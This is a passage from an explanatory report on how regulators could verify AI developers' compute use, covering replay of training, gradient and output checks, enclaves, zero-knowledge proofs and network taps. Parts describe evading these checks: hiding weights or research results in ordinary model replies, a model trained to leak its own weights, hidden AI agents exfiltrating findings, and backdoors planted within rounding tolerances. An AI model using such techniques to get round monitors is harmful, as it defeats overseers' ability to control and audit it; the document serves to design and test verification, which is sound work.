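If the developer and the verifier could make their chips do every operation in the same order, an honest replay would give exactly the same weights. The verifier could then compare hashes and wouldn't need a tolerance. According to Karvonen and colleagues, software that fixes the order regardless of how many requests the chip is handling can already remove much of the variation when a model produces outputs. This works only if the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same.

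Repeatable arithmetic can slow training and make the model less accurate. In 2021, Jia and colleagues turned on the repeatable settings in PyTorch, a common programming library, and the error from replaying a whole ResNet-20 run fell from 0.96 to 0.57. But training became much slower, and the model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy. For the larger ResNet-50, the settings didn't reduce the error at all. The newer software that Karvonen and colleagues describe suggests that these results are too pessimistic for a single type of chip.

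Results are harder to reconcile when the developer and verifier use different types of chip. In one method, the developer records how its chips rounded numbers during training so that the verifier can round the same way. Su and colleagues estimate that this adds 4.75 times as much computing overhead and takes more than 1,100 times as much storage as their own method. A verifier could also write software that imitates the developer's chips exactly, but would have to know how each type of chip orders and rounds its operations, and keep up with every software update.

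Su et al. and Karvonen et al. doubt that exact repeatability is practical across a fleet of mixed machines. Companies use several types of chip and write their own software to maximize performance, and fixing the order of operations can rule out the fastest way of doing a calculation. This objection is convincing for everything a developer runs in a month, but weaker for one large training run on one type of chip, where a regulator could reasonably ask the developer to accept some loss of speed.

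### Comparing gradients

Su and colleagues accept that honest replays will differ and try to measure the differences more precisely. Their method, OVIG, is for companies that pay a contractor to adapt an existing model. The company publishes the initial model, the data and the training procedure. After the contractor trains the model and commits to its checkpoints, a random draw selects the segments that a committee will replay.

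After replaying a segment, the committee has its own weights and the contractor's. It calculates a gradient from each, using the same batch of data, and compares the two gradients number by number. It then sorts the differences by size and checks about two dozen points along the range, such as the median and the 90th percentile, because a large change to a few numbers could go unnoticed in a single total. Each point has to be below a limit set by replaying honest training on ten types of chip, from Nvidia gaming cards to AMD's MI300X. For actual audits, Su and colleagues multiply these limits by three.

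Su and colleagues use gradients because training software often scales down or cuts off large gradients before it changes the weights, which can make cheating harder to see in the weights. The method caught every case in which the contractor skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with fewer digits than declared or altered the data. It also rejected some honest work. When they applied limits from one set-up to another, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055 percent and reached 1.1 percent at worst.

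Total computing rose by 14.3 percent when a committee of five replayed 5 percent of the run in segments of 2,000 steps. In that test, Su and colleagues trained only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion parameters. They used about 1 billion trainable parameters in a separate test of false rejections, but neither test comes close to training a frontier model from scratch.

The limits also need checking. Somebody has to calculate them by doing honest training runs on several types of chip, and OVIG assumes this person is honest. If the training code is secret, the verifier would have to run it somewhere secure or accept limits from the developer, which would benefit from loose ones.

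### Checking what a model wrote

Developers use much of their internal compute to generate model outputs, such as code written by their AI agents. A developer might declare that it used its best model for this work when it used a compressed copy, which would free some chips for undeclared work.

Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR to detect this. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software then picks one partly at random. If the developer and the verifier use the same random seed, the only remaining differences come from rounding. The verifier feeds the prompt and the declared output into its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each point. It can process all the tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them.

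In honest runs, more than 98 percent of the tokens match. When a token doesn't match, the verifier records how much higher a different token scored in its own calculation. It averages this over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs. Given one honest sample of about 300 tokens and one from a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the test would rate the compressed model's sample as more suspicious over 99.9 percent of the time. The developer doesn't have to do any extra computing, but it must use the agreed seeds.

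Small changes are harder to detect when the developer and the verifier use different chips. For Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues still needed no more than a few thousand tokens to detect each change they tried. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness of the output, because honest results from two types of Nvidia chip already differed by a similar amount.

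In another version of DiFR, the developer also sends short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. This version can detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But it shows only that the text and the calculations match, so a developer could produce the text another way and run the declared model over it afterwards.

For reinforcement learning, a verifier could use DiFR to check the model's attempts at a task and use replay to check the changes to the weights. The verifier would still have no equivalent of the seed that Choi and colleagues calculate from the data. They regard finding one as an open problem.

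### How many records does the verifier have to check?

All these methods check a sample, so the arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's inspections of chips. If a fraction p of the records is false, each random check misses with probability 1 − p, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A verifier that always recognises a false record therefore finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

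If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. To reach 95 percent, the verifier needs about 3 ÷ p checks, where p is the share of false records, so the second case requires about 3 million. In a long log, the number of checks needed depends on p and hardly at all on the length of the log.

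Whether a rate of one in a million matters depends on the claim. In the earlier example of a cluster with 7.2 million chip-hours a month, a millionth is about 7 chip-hours, far too little to train a dangerous model. But if the developer claims that it never trained on a particular document, a single false record could be enough to hide that it did. Sampling is therefore much better suited to claims about large amounts of computing than to claims about individual pieces of data.

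False alarms add up in the same way. At OVIG's average rate of 0.055 percent, an honest developer would have an 81 percent chance of failing at least one of 3,000 checks. A failed check therefore can't count as proof of cheating. The verifier would have to replay the segment again, preferably on the same type of chip the developer used, and see whether the difference persists.

Su and colleagues use a deposit to make a small sample sufficient. In their example, the committee replays 25 of 500 segments, so a contractor that tampers with only one has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. To deter tampering, they require the contractor to pay a deposit of about $490, which it loses if it fails the audit. This may deter a contractor that mainly wants to save on computing. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous model has far more to gain, so the deposit would have to be much larger. A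 domestic regulator could rely on fines and prosecution instead, but a rival state would need to check a larger sample.

### Replay without handing over the model

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the weights, data and code and will keep them secret. A developer might give this access to a regulator under a strict legal duty of secrecy, but would be unlikely to give it to a foreign government. The regulator would also need chips that can reproduce parts of the run.

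Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the hardware the verifier needs. The developer replays a chosen segment of the training run on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often, and the verifier picks a smaller segment within it. They repeat this until the segment is small enough for the verifier's machines. The verifier would still have to see the weights and data for that segment.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that keeps the weights on the developer's premises. It is for customers who pay the developer to fine-tune a proprietary model, which means training it further on the customer's data. The customer never receives the weights, so it can't replay any of the training. A trusted execution environment on the developer's side does the replay and sends the customer only the verdict.

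Large models don't fit in such an enclave's memory, so Jin and colleagues divide the run into blocks. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which uses the numbers produced by the layer below. One block might cover four neighbouring layers for eight training steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks some blocks at random. The enclave loads each one, checks the saved numbers against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results within a tolerance. Because each block's output is the next block's input, the company can't alter a block without creating a mismatch somewhere.

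The training itself runs on ordinary accelerators outside the enclave, which saves a lot of time. Training even a fairly small image model entirely inside the enclave took 31 times as long as normal. With AFTUNE, training took 11 to 28 percent longer for Qwen3-14B and 18 to 36 percent longer for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes, and several enclaves could check blocks in parallel.

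Storage is a more serious problem. With Qwen3-14B, the company had to store at least 179 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. Training a frontier model from scratch involves vastly more data, so a developer would probably have to save far fewer intermediate results and recalculate the rest when the verifier asked for them.

The customer is more likely to catch cheating if it knows what kind to look for. Suppose the company replaces a tenth of the training data with harmful examples. Checking a random 20 percent of all blocks would catch this only 36 percent of the time. If the customer checks only the blocks where data enters the model, a 10 percent sample catches it 98 percent of the time. Changing a tenth of the weights at a single step is harder to catch, and checking half of all the blocks would find it only 50 percent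 of the time.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a developer could cheat while staying within the tolerance. When the model's outputs were calculated in a common 16-bit number format, the enclave's checks sometimes failed to distinguish harmful changes from rounding errors. A 32-bit format reduced the rounding errors by a factor of 1,000 or more and solved the problem. For training, they found that planting a backdoor required changes to the weights far larger than any rounding error, even in the 16-bit format. This is more reassuring than Su and colleagues' results, but the attacks were different. AFTUNE also uses a single total distance to check the replayed weights, so it would be worth testing against small changes at many steps, as Su and colleagues did.

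A developer could use a similar arrangement for its own training runs, but it would have to keep the data secret as well as the weights. The enclave could check the data against hashes the developer committed to before training. The verifier would learn that the committed data had produced the model, but not what the data contained. For the verifier to learn whether it included something specific, such as instructions for making weapons, the enclave would also have to run an agreed search of the data, much like the tests in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype.

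The developer would still own the machine that contains the enclave, and Jin and colleagues assume that nobody can break into the enclave. A verifier that doesn't accept this assumption could ask for the replay to run on an isolated cluster that both sides have inspected. Choi and colleagues also suggest this, with the developer sending only hashes until the data and weights reach that cluster.

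## Can zero-knowledge proofs do the job without any trusted hardware?

Replay keeps a developer's weights secret only if it runs on a machine that both sides trust, such as an enclave or an isolated cluster. A zero-knowledge proof needs no such machine because its guarantee rests on mathematics. The developer generates the proof on its own hardware, and the verifier checks it on an ordinary computer. Generating these proofs used to be far too slow for language models, but it has become much faster since 2024, at least for proving what a finished model wrote.

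### What a proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof proves one precise statement, such as "the model with this hash, given this prompt, produces this reply". The developer knows the secret part, here the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the properties such a system needs. Completeness means an honest developer can always prove a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the secret except that the statement is true.

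Completeness in cryptography is different from completeness in compute accounting. A proof system can be complete in the cryptographic sense and still give no information about undeclared work.

### Turning a matrix multiplication into equations

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose matrix A holds some weights, in the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B holds the input, in the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer claims that their product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). That claim amounts to four equations:

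- 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19
- 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22
- 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43
- 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50

The verifier could work out all four entries of C, but Freivalds' algorithm takes less computation. The verifier picks random numbers, say r = (3, 10), and multiplies B by r to get (75, 101). Multiplying A by that result gives (277, 629). Multiplying C by r also gives (277, 629), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 20 instead of 19 in C, the last multiplication would have given 280 instead of 277, and the claim would have failed.

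The test would miss that error only if the first random number were 0. The chance of that is one in two billion, because the number is drawn from two billion possible values. The test saves more work as the matrices get larger. For two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, computing the full product takes about 4.4 × 10¹² multiplications, while the test takes about 8 × 10⁸.

In this test the verifier sees the matrices. To keep them secret, the developer commits to them and uses a related method called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck as a series of short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, the developer answers with a short formula, and the number of terms left to check halves, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The last round leaves a claim about a single value calculated from the committed matrix, which the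 developer can prove without showing the rest. Random masks hide what the answers would otherwise reveal. In practice the developer usually gets the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so the verifier needn't take part and can check the proof later.

These systems calculate with whole numbers below a large prime p, and a result that reaches p wraps around to 0. A dishonest developer could exploit this, because 5 and p + 5 count as the same number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by also proving limits on the numbers, so that no calculation in the model can wrap around.

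Some steps, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums of products. For these, the developer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

Proofs are slow because they have to cover every intermediate number in the computation. In Solberg's system, the developer has to commit to about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters.

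### Proofs of what a model wrote

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. This took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, according to Xia and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues add 986 seconds for committing to the weights, which the developer needs to do only once per model.

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the pass itself requires 2 × 13 billion × 2,048, or about 5.3 × 10¹³, operations. At the A100's rated peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this would take 0.17 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds at 40 percent utilisation. The proof took roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times as long.

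Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply this way would take 18 days. That estimate is based on a separate proof for each token, but newer systems prove many tokens at once.

Anthropic released one of these, FlashProve, in November 2026. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 20 seconds. The proof took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model in vLLM, a widely used program, or 94 times at the heaviest load. An older system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according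 to Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together. Proving a single request takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method.

Solberg's system took 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, at a cost of 6.4 cents. He gives the overhead as 41 to 50 times compared with his own software for running the model, but it is about 90 times compared with faster, more ordinary software, which is similar to FlashProve's overhead. His proofs aren't zero-knowledge yet, because each one reveals a little about the weights. He calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model.

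So the overhead has fallen from thousands to below a hundred in about two years. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois discussed this decline at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, and the organisers wrote in their summary that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Even if proving an output took only 72 times as much computing as producing it, no developer would prove everything. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster, AI agents and other outputs used 1.44 million chip-hours in a month. Proving them all would take more than 100 million chip-hours, 14 times what the whole cluster can deliver in that month. But the developer could commit to all the outputs and let the verifier choose one in a thousand to prove. The proofs would then need 7 to 9 percent as much computing as the outputs, or less than 2 percent of the cluster's time, which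 the developer would also have to declare.

Rerunning the same sample would take far less compute than proving it, but someone would need a trusted place to run the secret model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values, which takes milliseconds, and opens only a few paths through the network. The method relies on the verifier being able to tell different models apart by those values, which is a weaker basis than cryptography. The developer also has to reveal some of its weights.

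A zero-knowledge proof also replaces trust in a chip with trust in software. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's security properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program all describe the same system. A mistake in the program that checks the zero-knowledge proofs could cause it to accept a false one.

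### Proofs of training

A training step is harder to prove than inference because the computer also has to calculate the gradient and update the weights. Most demonstrations for language models have avoided much of this extra work by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

VeriLoRA (2026) takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one such step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues estimate that this is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, depending on how many extra weights the developer trains, but Xia and colleagues found no model size in the paper to compare with VeriLoRA's. Its method also combines the steps into one final proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second.

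When training changes all the weights, the published results are for much smaller models. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

Nobody has proved a frontier training run, but we can estimate the cost. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang assume a budget of $100 million for a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The table multiplies this by three possible overheads. The last column assumes that the run has a million equal steps and that the verifier picks 300 at random, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that falsified 1 percent of the steps.

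| Overhead of the proof | Whole run | 300 random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 times (an estimate that Baker and colleagues reported in 2025) | $50 trillion | $15 billion |
| 1,000 times (VeriLoRA) | $100 billion | $30 million |
| 100 times (if proofs of training became as efficient as proofs of outputs) | $10 billion | $3 million |

Proving a whole run is infeasible in every row of the table. Proving a random sample starts to look feasible at an overhead of 1,000, but VeriLoRA reached that figure only by leaving most of the weights unchanged, so full training would probably have a higher overhead.

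Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a finished model's score on test questions. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, then proves the score. The proof takes the same amount of computation however long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds. A regulator could use this instead of an audit in an enclave if the test questions don't need to stay secret from the developer. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model or on what data.

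### Exact integers and secret designs

Freivalds' algorithm and sumcheck work because exact arithmetic gives the same answer in any order. AI chips round as they go, so A × (B × r) and C × r can differ slightly even for honest work, which the test would then reject. Most systems therefore run their proofs on an integer version of the model.

The integer version of a model doesn't always agree with the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. For two newer models, the integer versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer might accept them for real work. But the developer can't run the original model and use the integer version to prove its replies. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*,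 reports that none of 192 replies from the original model matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. This is to be expected, because Solberg cites disagreement at 7 to 9 percent of positions, and even at 7 percent a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts some other tokens, but a proof made with it shows less.

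In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove the rounded arithmetic directly by limiting how far rounding may move each operation's result. The main test took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A dishonest developer might also be able to exploit the limits, as with the tolerances in replay.

Integer versions are less useful for training. Developers train frontier models with rounded arithmetic, so a proof about integer training would be about a different model from the one they trained.

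Most systems also reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, because the verifier needs it to know which equations to check. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and in Liang and colleagues' protocol the two sides agree on the architecture at the start. This reveals nothing new about a released open model, but an unreleased architecture may be one of the research results the developer most wants to protect. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

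### A 2026 design for frontier runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design meant to deal with both problems. Before training, the developer writes a specification of one complete training step, including the architecture, the number formats and the order of the data. It then publishes a single hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the initial weights.

During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between machines so that the verifier can compare these hashes with the developer's own records. A random draw decides which parts to check, but only after an auditor has signed this chain of hashes. The developer then loads the stored weights, repeats the chosen part on its own chips, and proves that this computation used the committed values, followed the chips' rounding rules, and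 produced results that agree with the recorded traffic where they crossed the network.

A public checking program takes the specification as a private input, so the same program works for any model and the auditor sees only a hash of the specification. The auditor can still learn the number of layers and the approximate size. Because the auditor can't tell from the hash what kind of training the specification describes, the developer also commits to claims about it, such as a maximum number of operations. Each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the maximum.

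Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Most of that comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, which they put at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The added cost looks higher for larger runs. With long texts, one part of the calculation slows down by up to 82 percent. When developers split single layers across several chips, as is common for the largest models, the existing repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 percent. The low estimate depends on new software for such splitting that nobody has yet shown working.

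Proving one sampled step involves about 2.6 × 10¹³ small equations, and 1,024 chips together could prove about 10⁹ per second, so each proof would take a little over seven hours, or 7,400 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price Solberg gives for a different Nvidia chip, each proof would add about $18,500 to the cost, and 1 percent of a $100 million budget would pay for 54 of them. A sample that small would reliably catch a developer only if it had falsified more than about 5 percent of the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to spend less than 1 percent by using a mixture of challenges. Their figure also covers only 2,048 tokens at a time, while a real step at this scale processes millions, so the auditor would have to sample within each step as well.

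Rounding also weakens the guarantee. With exact integers, Freivalds' algorithm would almost certainly catch even a single wrong entry. It doesn't work with rounded numbers, so the auditor instead checks 4,605 random entries from each matrix product. This would almost certainly catch a developer that changed 1 percent of the entries. If the developer changed one in 10,000, which is more than 3,000 entries in a typical matrix, the chance of catching it at that step would be about 37 percent.

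The paper lists thirteen open problems:

1. Find a shortcut like Freivalds' algorithm that tolerates rounding.
2. Cut the equations needed for each multiplication and addition from about 90 to between 30 and 50.
3. Prove the gradient calculation, in the chips' own arithmetic, for a language model with at least a million parameters.
4. Make the slowest part of that calculation repeatable with less than a 5 percent slowdown.
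5. Describe each type of chip's rounding precisely enough to generate its equations automatically.
6. Build an open, tamper-evident device that can hash network traffic at 400 gigabits per second.
7. Match the bytes on the cables to the numbers in the training run.
8. Observe the traffic between chips inside one server.
9. Tell hardware faults from deliberate changes.
10. Cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.
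11. Cover reinforcement learning.
12. Cover runs spread over several data centres, where different organisations control the links.
13. Translate ordinary training code into the specification automatically.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the third problem the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The seventh problem is hard because machines add up one another's partial results as they pass them along, so the data crossing a cable may not correspond to any number in the developer's records. Hardware faults matter because a run of this size probably has between 100 and 1,000 that go unnoticed at the time, and a developer could pass off tampering as one of them.

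The tenth and eleventh problems limit what the design could show about internal compute today, because many frontier models are mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning is the kind of training that OpenAI paused. The paper suggests starting with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as writing code that passes its tests, and committing in advance to the random seeds used for the model's attempts. It predicts a working proof of concept within about 36 months. That seems optimistic, since the third problem requires only a million parameters and the target has 405 billion.

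### Which computation did the developer prove?

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly, but not where or when it was done. A developer could train a forbidden model on its main cluster, carry out a small permitted run on a few spare machines and produce valid proofs for every step of the permitted run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise this danger, so their design records network traffic. The recording requires either a device that the auditor installs or network cards that attest to their own software, so the design still needs trusted hardware, though not trusted AI chips.

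Without trusted hardware, a developer can still prove claims about a committed model, for example that it wrote a certain reply or reached a certain score. Once the open problems are solved, the developer may also be able to prove that committed code and data produced certain weights. For these claims, a zero-knowledge proof can replace the enclave and its signing key. Recent systems such as FlashProve build their commitments from hashes, which should stay secure for longer than the elliptic curves behind zkLLM.

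Claims about how a cluster was used need more than a zero-knowledge proof. In compute accounting, a proof would stop a developer from inventing a training run to account for unexplained chip-hours. It wouldn't stop the developer from exaggerating a genuine run or counting it twice, so the verifier would still need dated commitments and its own measurements of the chips.

Anthropic says in its post on FlashProve that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). During a pause like OpenAI's, a proof could show which model had written a particular piece of code, but not that the company had stopped training another model.

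## Can instruments outside the chips check the developer's account?

A zero-knowledge proof covers only the computation the developer chose to prove, and a signed report covers only the chip that signed it. To find out what else the machines did, a verifier could put its own instruments on the cluster's power and network cables, because the cluster needs electricity to compute and a network connection to deliver its results.

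### Following one request

Cankaya's working draft for MIRI contains a detailed plan for the network side. He says he makes firm assertions in it so that experts will correct them, and he includes questions for readers throughout.

The plan divides a cluster into pods. A pod can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, and its only connection to the outside is a cable with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic and hashes it. Suppose one of the developer's AI agents asks a model in the pod to write a test for some code. The request would go through the system like this:

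1. The request enters the pod through the monitored cable, and the model's reply leaves the same way.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small pieces into which networks divide data. It can't tell where the request begins or ends. It also hashes everything else on the cable, such as file transfers and administrators' logins.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. The developer and the verifier both store them. The developer also calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
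4. The developer keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it. It also writes a manifest, which lists the request, file or other item that each group of hashes belongs to.
5. Some time later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes, which happens to include this request. It sends its choice over a one-way link to the evaluation environment, a small set of isolated computers inside the developer's building.
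6. The developer loads the matching traffic into the evaluation environment, with the details needed to repeat the calculation.
7. At least three separate computer systems hash the traffic and compare the result with the stored hashes. The developer trusts one of these systems, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. Each system then runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded reply.
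8. Each system checks whether the workload followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list. If the systems agree, the verdict goes to both sides. When there is no problem, it may contain nothing but the hashes that the verifier chose.

A developer that can't supply data matching a hash has failed the check, but if a replay gives a different reply, the developer may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three systems disagree, there is no verdict and the two sides have to investigate, though Cankaya leaves open how. He worries that a cheating developer could blame every mismatch on a fault, and that a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

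The developer also has reason to distrust the tap, which belongs to the verifier and handles confidential traffic. A rigged tap could send correct hashes while hiding stolen data in the brightness or timing of the light that carries them. The developer's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back before it leaves the building, and can also change its timing. The verifier doesn't trust that equipment, so its tap receives a copy of the outgoing light and checks that the hashes haven't changed.

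The evaluation environment has a similar problem, because replaying a large model requires fast AI chips that are too complicated for the verifier to trust. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer controls these chips. It gives them the inputs but not the developer's recorded reply, then compares their output with that reply itself, so a rigged chip can't fake a match by copying the reply.

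All this is much more elaborate than measuring a cluster's total computation. Cankaya thinks totals aren't enough because the hardest violation to detect is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as AI agents continuing their research during a pause. Detecting this requires examining the requests themselves, and he would leave most of that work to software, including AI inspectors. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a developer that cheats today risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

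### What exists and what is only a design

Nobody has built the whole system. According to Cankaya's survey of earlier work, some of its parts are on sale or have worked in a laboratory, but mostly for other purposes.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Commercial taps that copy and record traffic; the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 such devices | A commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed with fixed circuits and no software |
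| Filter for signals hidden in timing and packet headers | A research prototype built on a programmable network switch | A version with fixed circuits |
| Exact replay | A program by Cankaya that reproduces the rounding of one model with 4 billion parameters | A version fast enough for routine use |
| Evaluation environment | Arms-control devices that analyse measurements of a nuclear warhead and release only a yes or no | A working version for AI workloads |
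| Shielding against radio and power-line signals | Standards for secure rooms | Shielding and filters that factories can make cheaply in large numbers |

The filter matters because later checks of the hashed data can't detect some hidden signals, such as changes in timing. Cankaya and colleagues specify a gateway that removes these signals as traffic passes through it. An earlier version of their paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), covers only how to collect evidence of what ran, not how to decide whether the declared workloads followed the rules.

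Cankaya is more optimistic about replay than Karvonen and colleagues, who doubted that exact repeatability was practical across mixed machines. He argues that the developer can keep its ordinary software if it avoids calculations whose order can vary between runs and records the type of chip, the software versions, the weights and how it divided the model among chips. During inference, the only other detail that keeps changing is how many requests the chips process together, which the developer can record as a single number. The evaluation environment can then imitate the original rounding on different hardware. So far the evidence comes from one unoptimised program and one small model.

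Training is a larger gap, and it takes up much of a developer's internal compute. The cable into a pod carries requests and replies, but chips that train a model together exchange their results over much faster networks inside the cluster. To monitor training, the verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one pod or put taps on the fast networks. Cankaya says such taps would probably have to sample the traffic, because there is too much to copy in full. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether simple fibre splitters work at those speeds.

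### How much could a hidden workload send out?

A network tap can't stop a pod from running an undeclared workload. But the workload's results are of little use until they leave the pod, and every message on the monitored cable must have an explanation. A developer could still try to hide the results inside legitimate replies. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a way to limit how much the developer could hide.

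The better a verifier can predict a model's output from the permitted computation, the less secret information the output can carry. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, or 2¹⁷. If the developer could write anything it liked, each token could carry 17 bits of secret information. But if the verifier knows the model, the prompt and the random seed, it can work out nearly every token in advance. A token it predicts with certainty carries no secret information, but if rounding makes two tokens equally plausible, the choice between them can carry one bit. If that happens once in 50 tokens, the reply can carry an average of 0.02 secret bits per token, about 0.1 percent of the original 17.

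In the proposed system, all traffic passes through a device that belongs to the verifier and records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier regularly picks an output at random. The developer must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts this output well. The paper describes three ways of doing this without revealing the weights or the prompts:

- The developer repeats the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
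- The verifier repeats the computation inside an enclosure that the developer controls.
- The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof, so neither side needs an enclosure.

The paper also discusses possible attacks and sketches a plan for a prototype. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related method on four open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. The method works much like DiFR and is meant to detect attackers who take over a server and smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies.

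For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the output to carry hidden information undetected. If a company's servers produce a terabyte of output a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company whose models write billions of replies.

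These limits are much more useful for checking claims about moving model weights than claims about sending text. Half a percent of a terabyte a day is 5 gigabytes, which is slow for moving a frontier model's weights but enough for about 800 million words of plain text. A group of hidden AI agents could send out everything they discovered using only a tiny part of that allowance.

The same is true of leaks that bypass the network cable, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping these below a few kilobits per second is far more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leave the building, but nearly two million words could leave every day. The answer to a research question, such as which of two training methods worked better, might need only one bit. Limits on hidden information could therefore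 support a claim that no secretly trained model left a cluster, but they are poor evidence that no secret research took place there.

The check also accepts anything that the approved model actually produces. Rinberg and colleagues exclude models that give away their own weights as part of their intended behaviour. This exclusion is serious when the developer is the suspect, because the developer trained the model and may have taught it to give away its weights. Somebody would have to examine the model before approving it.

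Developers have their own reason to install such equipment. In a summary of their paper, Rinberg and colleagues say Anthropic already limits how much data can leave its servers, to slow down anyone trying to steal its weights. Replay would make that limit much stricter and would also reveal bugs in the software that runs the models. A regulator could get part of its evidence from a security system the developer wanted anyway.

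### Recognising training from the electric current

A chip's power use changes from moment to moment with the work it is doing. Unlike inference, training involves updating the model's weights. How long an update takes depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory, so the arithmetic circuits have less to do and power use briefly drops.

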